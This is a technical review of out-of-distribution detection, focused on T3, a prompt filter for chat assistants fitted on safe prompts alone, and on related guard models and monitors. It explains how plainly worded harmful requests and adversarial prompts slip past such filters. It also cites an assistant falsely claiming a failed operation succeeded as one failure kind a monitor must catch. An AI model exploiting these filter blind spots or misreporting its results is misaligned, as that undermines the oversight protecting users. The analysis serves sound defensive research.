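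Balachandran reports a similar example in text, from a different investigation. With an SST-2 classifier, he varied how strongly the distance adjusts for the spread of the familiar data, from the full Mahalanobis distance to ordinary straight-line distance. The AUROC rose from 0.868 to 0.908 on 20 Newsgroups but fell from 0.838 to 0.808 on MNLI. Someone who tuned this setting on 20 Newsgroups would report the improvement without seeing the drop on MNLI.

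The sign of a score can also be tuned. The original head-masking score, which summarises the changes in a single number, had an AUROC of 0.192 for the same classifier and 20 Newsgroups. Reversing the sign would give 0.808, but knowing to do that requires labelled OOD texts.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing all settings using familiar data, or OOD datasets that aren't part of the final test. Zhang and colleagues' separately tuned thresholds for banking requests weren't chosen this way, so their results are a fair comparison between models but an optimistic estimate of how well the models would perform at a bank.

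### An objection to the detectors themselves

In *Position*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that most OOD detectors would fail even on a perfect benchmark. Scores based on embeddings measure whether an input's features are unusual, and scores based on logits measure whether the classifier is unsure of its label, but neither measures the probability that the input comes from a different distribution. When a classifier is trained only on familiar classes, nothing in the training requires it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

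In their simplest demonstration, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95 percent accurate, but it gave dogs almost the same embeddings as cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Telling cats from airplanes doesn't require knowing how cats differ from dogs. Zhang and colleagues' banking classifier had the same problem, because it had never needed to distinguish the amount of a bill from its due date.

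Classifiers can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and so have more than one correct label. Classifiers are unsure about these photographs, and logit-based scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, as about familiar images.

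The paper's evidence from text is weaker. Li and colleagues tested BART, a pre-trained language model, fine-tuned on MNLI. Four logit-based scores missed 95 to 96 percent of SNLI pairs, about the same as guessing. But SNLI uses the same three labels as MNLI, so this is a background shift, and the classifier may well have labelled most of those pairs correctly. The other OOD dataset, QNLI, is a better example of a new task because it pairs questions with sentences that may answer them. The scores missed 83 to 88 percent of QNLI pairs according to the paper's table, although the main text says more than 92 percent.

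Li and colleagues also find that adding an "anything else" class works only when its training examples resemble the later OOD inputs. A classifier trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as OOD examples, rejected bottles and cans but couldn't reliably reject hamsters and mice. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for the version of AP-OOD that trains on OOD texts. Li and colleagues add that methods that estimate a model's uncertainty about its own parameters become less useful as familiar data accumulate, because that uncertainty shrinks whether or not unfamiliar inputs exist.

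Modelling the familiar data more accurately doesn't fully solve the problem either. In one of the paper's examples, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Ranking them by $x$ itself gives 0.921, but only because the unfamiliar inputs lie mostly to the right, which a detector can't learn from familiar data alone. If they were centred on −2 instead, ranking by $x$ would give 0.079, while ranking by distance from 0 would still give 0.855.

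### Replies, and what a better protocol can repair

Balachandran replies that Li and colleagues describe a limit of the detectors on clean benchmarks, while the leak was a fault in one benchmark that a better protocol removed. His clean results partly support Li and colleagues. The supervised reader scored between 0.87 and 1.00 across 19 clean settings, and the detectors scored lower in nearly all of them. The gap was 0.001 for CIFAR-10 against photographs of house numbers, and usually between 0.02 and 0.10 when the unfamiliar class resembled the familiar ones.

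A second reply is that larger pre-trained models supply the missing features. Barkley and Culbertson (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested 59 combinations of model and task in vision and language. They report that unmodified embeddings allowed accurate detection without class labels, and that the choice of detector mattered less as the models grew. This answers the complaint that a classifier learns only what separates its own classes, since these embeddings don't come from a classifier trained on the reference task. But the score still measures how unusual the features are.

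Scale has not removed the problem on hard image tests. Li and colleagues found that a linear classifier with access to OOD examples still had an error of more than 5 percent when using features from their largest model, which was trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong because a non-linear classifier might do better on the same features. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 30 classifiers with up to 6.7 billion parameters, each with 21 detectors. The best combination still accepted 64.4 percent of OOD images as familiar.

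The likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned language model and its original version comes closest to what Li and colleagues ask for, because it compares two explanations of where a text came from. The ratio still depends on how well the original model represents unfamiliar text.

The 0.326 for memos was low because memos had been used in training, and holding them out raised it to 0.911. The 0.574 for Mac hardware posts has a different cause, since those posts were already held out. A linear classifier trained on labelled Mac posts reached 0.910. The 0.336 gap between the two scores comes from information that the embeddings contain but that the detectors couldn't use without examples of the class. The classifier still fell about 0.09 short of perfect detection, so either the embeddings lack the remaining information or a linear classifier can't extract it.

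Better protocols can keep trained classes out of the fit set, remove familiar inputs from the OOD set and separate tuning from testing, but they can't supply those examples. Leave-class-out also can't remove a class from the pre-training data. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply for image models whose pre-training data had included the OOD classes, while accuracy on the familiar classes barely changed. A RoBERTa model that has never been fine-tuned on Mac hardware posts may still have been pre-trained on a lot of text about Macs.

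## A prompt filter that treats safe requests as the reference

Companies that run chat assistants often put a filter in front of the model to stop harmful requests. Most of these filters are classifiers trained on examples of harmful text. Ganguly and colleagues argue that an attacker can get past such a filter by finding a kind of harmful prompt that its training examples left out. Their filter, T3, learns from safe prompts alone and flags prompts that differ from typical safe use.

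The filter treats safe requests as in-distribution (ID) texts and harmful ones as out-of-distribution (OOD) texts. The reference consists of about 40,000 prompts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three public collections of instructions to assistants. The OOD sets are collections of hate speech, toxic comments and harmful requests.

### Twelve numbers for each prompt

T3 computes an embedding of each prompt with three ready-made sentence encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and scales it to length 1. For each encoder, it then draws a ball around every embedding. The ball around a reference prompt reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the reference prompts. The ball around a new prompt reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts in the batch. With $m$ reference prompts, this gives four statistics:

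- **Precision** is 1 if the new prompt lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- **Density** is the number of reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by $km$.
- **Recall** is the share of reference prompts that lie inside the new prompt's ball.
- **Coverage** is 1 if the new prompt's ball contains any reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose embeddings have one coordinate, $k = 1$, and four reference prompts are at 0, 1, 2.2 and 3.6. Their balls have radii of 1, 1, 1.2 and 1.4. Three new prompts are at 1.5, 8 and 8.5. The one at 1.5 lies inside the balls around 1 and 2.2, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/4. Its nearest neighbour in the batch is 6.5 away, so its own ball contains all four reference prompts, and its recall and coverage are both 1. The prompt at 8 lies outside every reference ball, and its own ball, with a radius of 0.5, contains no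 reference prompts, so all four of its statistics are 0.

T3 uses three encoders to compute twelve numbers for each prompt, then fits a density model to the numbers from safe prompts. The model is either a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, or a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around most of the data. A prompt gets a high OOD score if its numbers fit the model poorly.

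A prompt's recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in its batch. Without the prompt at 8.5, the nearest neighbour of the prompt at 8 would be 6.5 away. Its ball would then contain two reference prompts, so its recall would rise to 0.5 and its coverage to 1, although the prompt is the same. Benchmarks supply many harmful texts from one collection, so each probably has close neighbours. In a live service, a harmful prompt would more often arrive among unrelated harmless ones. This could matter a good deal, because T3 missed roughly 20 to 35 percent of harmful texts when Ganguly and colleagues used only precision and density, and under 2 percent when they used all four statistics.

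The paper also proves that the statistics can distinguish two distributions. Let $r(y) = p_{\text{safe}}(y)/p_{\text{harmful}}(y)$, and let $\lambda$ be the number of reference prompts per new prompt. Where safe and harmful prompts occupy the same region, the average coverage of a large batch of harmful prompts is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda k\, r(y)}\right]$$

This is lower than $1 - e^{-\lambda k}$, the value for safe prompts, whenever the two distributions differ. For example, if $\lambda k = 1$ and half the harmful prompts fall where $r = 1.5$ and half where $r = 0.5$, their average coverage is 0.585, compared with 0.632 for safe prompts. But the harmful prompts where $r = 1.5$ have a coverage of 0.777, so by this statistic they look more typical than the average safe prompt. The proof is about the average over a batch, so it doesn't show that a filter can judge each prompt correctly.

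### What the filter catches

Ganguly and colleagues call their main error rate FAR95. By this measure, T3 flags 2.0 percent of safe prompts on OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, while DuoGuard, the safety classifier they call the best baseline, flags 75.2 percent. On Davidson, a collection of hateful and offensive tweets, the rates are 3.5 and 61.7 percent.

However, counts elsewhere in the paper suggest that the reported rates measure the opposite error. They seem to be FPR95, the share of harmful texts accepted when 95 percent of safe ones are accepted. One test used 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, and its rate of 4.35 percent is 2 out of 46. Another used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, and its rate of 22.17 percent is 133 out of 600, while no whole number out of 1,500 gives that figure. On this reading, T3 misses 2.0 percent of the offensive tweets and flags 5 percent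 of safe prompts. If 1 prompt in 100 were harmful, about five in six flags would then be wrong.

The table uses this interpretation and lists AUROC, then the share of harmful texts missed, for the one-class SVM version of T3, DuoGuard, the commercial Perspective API, and plain nearest-neighbour distance computed with a single encoder.

| Harmful texts | T3 | DuoGuard | Perspective API | Nearest neighbour |
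|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 / 2.0% | 0.827 / 75.2% | 0.921 / 51.7% | 0.803 / 90.0% |
| Davidson | 0.991 / 3.5% | 0.895 / 61.7% | 0.979 / 10.7% | 0.772 / 94.3% |
| CivilComments | 0.968 / 17.2% | 0.879 / 67.4% | 0.971 / 14.1% | 0.800 / 87.9% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 / 17.3% | 0.824 / 93.3% | 0.790 / 95.6% | 0.425 / 100% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 / 87.6% | 0.853 / 80.6% | 0.792 / 84.3% | 0.221 / 99.7% |
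| XSTest | 0.580 / 87.6% | 0.842 / 78.1% | 0.793 / 73.8% | 0.450 / 100% |

Perspective is a stronger baseline than DuoGuard on the two tweet collections because it misses far fewer texts. On Davidson, T3's miss rate is 3 times lower than Perspective's and 18 times lower than DuoGuard's. On CivilComments, Perspective does slightly better than T3.

Some of the other baselines look worse than they are. LlamaGuard 3, another safety classifier, misses 100 percent on OffensEval because Ganguly and colleagues converted its verdicts into a few fixed scores. If a model scored this way labels more than 5 percent of safe prompts unsafe, the threshold may have to accept every prompt to accept 95 percent of the safe ones. When they used the model's probabilities instead, it missed 70 percent.

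T3's results depend on the encoders. With larger encoders, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the one-class SVM version missed about 40 percent of OffensEval, about twenty times its miss rate with the original encoders. Ganguly and colleagues present this test as confirmation that the method matters more than the encoder, since most of the older OOD methods still missed over 90 percent.

### The cost of running it

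Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, so that T3 could check answers as the model wrote them and stop a harmful one partway. With a check every 20 tokens on one Nvidia H200 processor, the time to answer 500 prompts rose from 6.34 to 6.44 seconds, or 1.5 percent. For 5,000 prompts, it rose from 38.0 to 40.3 seconds, or 6 percent. The added time is small because most of the checking happens while the processor would otherwise be waiting.

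This test used OPT-125M, which has about a fifth as many parameters as the Qwen encoder alone. With a larger model, the checks would take up a smaller share of the total time, but the processor might also have less idle time to run them in. The reference contained only 1,000 Alpaca prompts, so finding neighbours took less work than it would with 40,000. Ganguly and colleagues report timings for this setup but not how many harmful answers it caught. That number matters because the setup compares unfinished answers, in batches of 32, with a reference made of instructions.

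T3 can also check finished answers. Each batch took 60 to 156 milliseconds, compared with 41 to 108 for DuoGuard and 256 to 374 for PolyGuard, another safety classifier.

### Holding the source fixed

T3's best results in the table come from distinguishing tweets from instructions to an assistant. A filter that flagged every tweet would do at least as well. Both tweet collections also contain tweets that annotators judged inoffensive, so Ganguly and colleagues could have measured how often T3 flags those, but they don't report it.

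T3 separated harmful prompts about programming and human resources from general safe prompts with AUROCs above 0.99. It also scored between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a common geometric signature across subjects and languages. But these tests also lack matching sets of harmless prompts, such as ordinary programming questions or harmless prompts in Japanese, so they can't rule out that T3 flags the subject, the language or the dataset the prompts came from rather than the harm.

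*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much the source of a prompt can contribute to such results. Fomin used 18 datasets to train a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. Its AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but fell to 0.912 when he left the test dataset out of training. A separate classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6 percent accuracy. Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so knowing the dataset is often enough to know the label.

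T3 has no harmful examples to learn this shortcut from, but it could do well just by recognising its own reference collections, because the safe test prompts also come from them. Fomin's test could be adapted by fitting T3 on Alpaca and Dolly, then counting how many safe OpenAssistant prompts it flags. The T3 paper doesn't include such a test.

Ganguly and colleagues made one comparison within a single benchmark, OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse and toxic prompts that they should refuse. They refitted T3 on 3,500 of the harmless prompts and tested it on 1,500 other harmless prompts and 600 toxic ones. The one-class SVM version had an AUROC of 0.934 and missed 25.2 percent of the toxic prompts, while the Gaussian mixture version had an AUROC of 0.911 and missed 22.2 percent. DuoGuard missed 43.5 percent, and LlamaGuard 3 missed only 14.8 percent.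 This comparison is the best evidence that T3 responds to more than the dataset a prompt came from, although the toxic prompts may differ from the harmless ones in style.

The paper presents these figures as a reduction in over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. But if they are FPR95, the threshold fixes over-refusal at about 5 percent, and the figures measure how many toxic prompts get through. Refitting also puts alarming but harmless prompts in the reference, so the test doesn't measure how often T3 would refuse a question like "How do I kill a frozen process?" if a company fitted it on ordinary instructions.

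A stricter comparison uses HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired assistant responses in which people preferred one to the other. With the preferred responses as the reference and the rejected ones as OOD, every method scored about 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues explain that even the preferred responses contain a lot of toxic language, and that the two responses in a pair may differ by a single word. People may also prefer a response for reasons unrelated to safety, so this result is weak evidence about harmful prompts in general. However, an appendix lists HH-RLHF as a fourth source of reference prompts. If the appendix is correct, T3's reference in the main experiments may contain some of the language that the filter is supposed to flag as unusual.

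WildGuardMix could have provided a better test. It labels each prompt as harmful or harmless and, separately, as adversarial or not, where an adversarial prompt is one written to get around a model's safeguards. But Ganguly and colleagues took the safe half of the test from their usual collections, so the two halves came from different sources. They also counted a prompt as harmful if it had either label, so flagging a harmless adversarial prompt counted as a success. On the part of the dataset that people had labelled, T3 had an AUROC of 0.888 and missed 36.6 percent of the prompts counted as harmful. If all the test prompts had come from WildGuardMix, the two labels could have been used to measure separately how often T3 flags harmful prompts in plain wording and harmless ones in unusual wording.

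### Harmful but ordinary, harmless but unusual

Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts must depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. Even if that is true, a person can also ask for dangerous information in a plain sentence, and such a request may differ from thousands of harmless ones only in its purpose.

The results on BeaverTails and XSTest are consistent with this. BeaverTails contains questions about harmful subjects, and XSTest pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones in similar wording. The one-class SVM version of T3 missed 87.6 percent of the texts from each, and DuoGuard and Perspective did better. The simpler distances did worse than guessing. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.272 on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, so those instructions usually looked more typical than the safe prompts. Saghir found the same reversal with hateful messages.

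Ganguly and colleagues offer one counterexample, in which T3 missed only 2 of 46 harmful requests that another group had reworded to look harmless. But all 46 came from one source and shared a style, while the safe prompts came from Dolly, so the high score may reflect their style.

The opposite error is flagging harmless requests that are unusual, such as those from someone who pastes in an error log or writes in dialect. Suppose 100,000 prompts include 1,000 harmful ones, and 600 of the harmful prompts and 3,000 of the harmless ones have unusual wording. A perfect detector of unusual wording would miss 400 harmful prompts and flag 3,000 harmless ones. Better OOD detection can't reduce either number, because both errors come from using unusual wording to identify harm.

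### Filters that keep the two questions apart

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter built on GPT-2 that treats plainly worded prompts as ID, whether they are safe or unsafe. Its OOD examples are prompts altered to no longer resemble natural language. The OOD score therefore only needs to recognise an unfamiliar form, while the filter learns from labelled examples which ordinary prompts are unsafe. The filter can then update itself on new kinds of attack. The researchers measured the OOD detector's false alarms on 314 safe and 640 unsafe prompts in natural language, so flagging an unsafe prompt as OOD counted as an error.

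*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) combines a guard model with an OOD detector. The guard model, trained on safe and unsafe conversations, judges whether a conversation is harmful, and the detector judges whether it is unlike the training data. The researchers trained their own guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, such as an assistant claiming that a failed operation had succeeded. In three of the seven test sets, the prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts and only the assistant's final response is unusual, so a detector can't succeed just by detecting a new source of prompts.

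At a low false-alarm rate on familiar safe conversations, the guard model alone caught 39 percent of the new failures on average. Adding detectors based on Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised this to 45 percent, a larger gain than Feng and colleagues got from a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. The experiment did not include T3, and there appears to be no independent evaluation of that filter.

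Feng and colleagues acknowledge that unusual conversations can be safe, so their benchmark includes 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, a kind of control that T3's language tests lack. They suggest adding harmless but unusual conversations to the training data so that the detector stops flagging them. Ganguly and colleagues also recommend combining T3 with a model that can reason about intent, for prompts near the boundary between safe and harmful.
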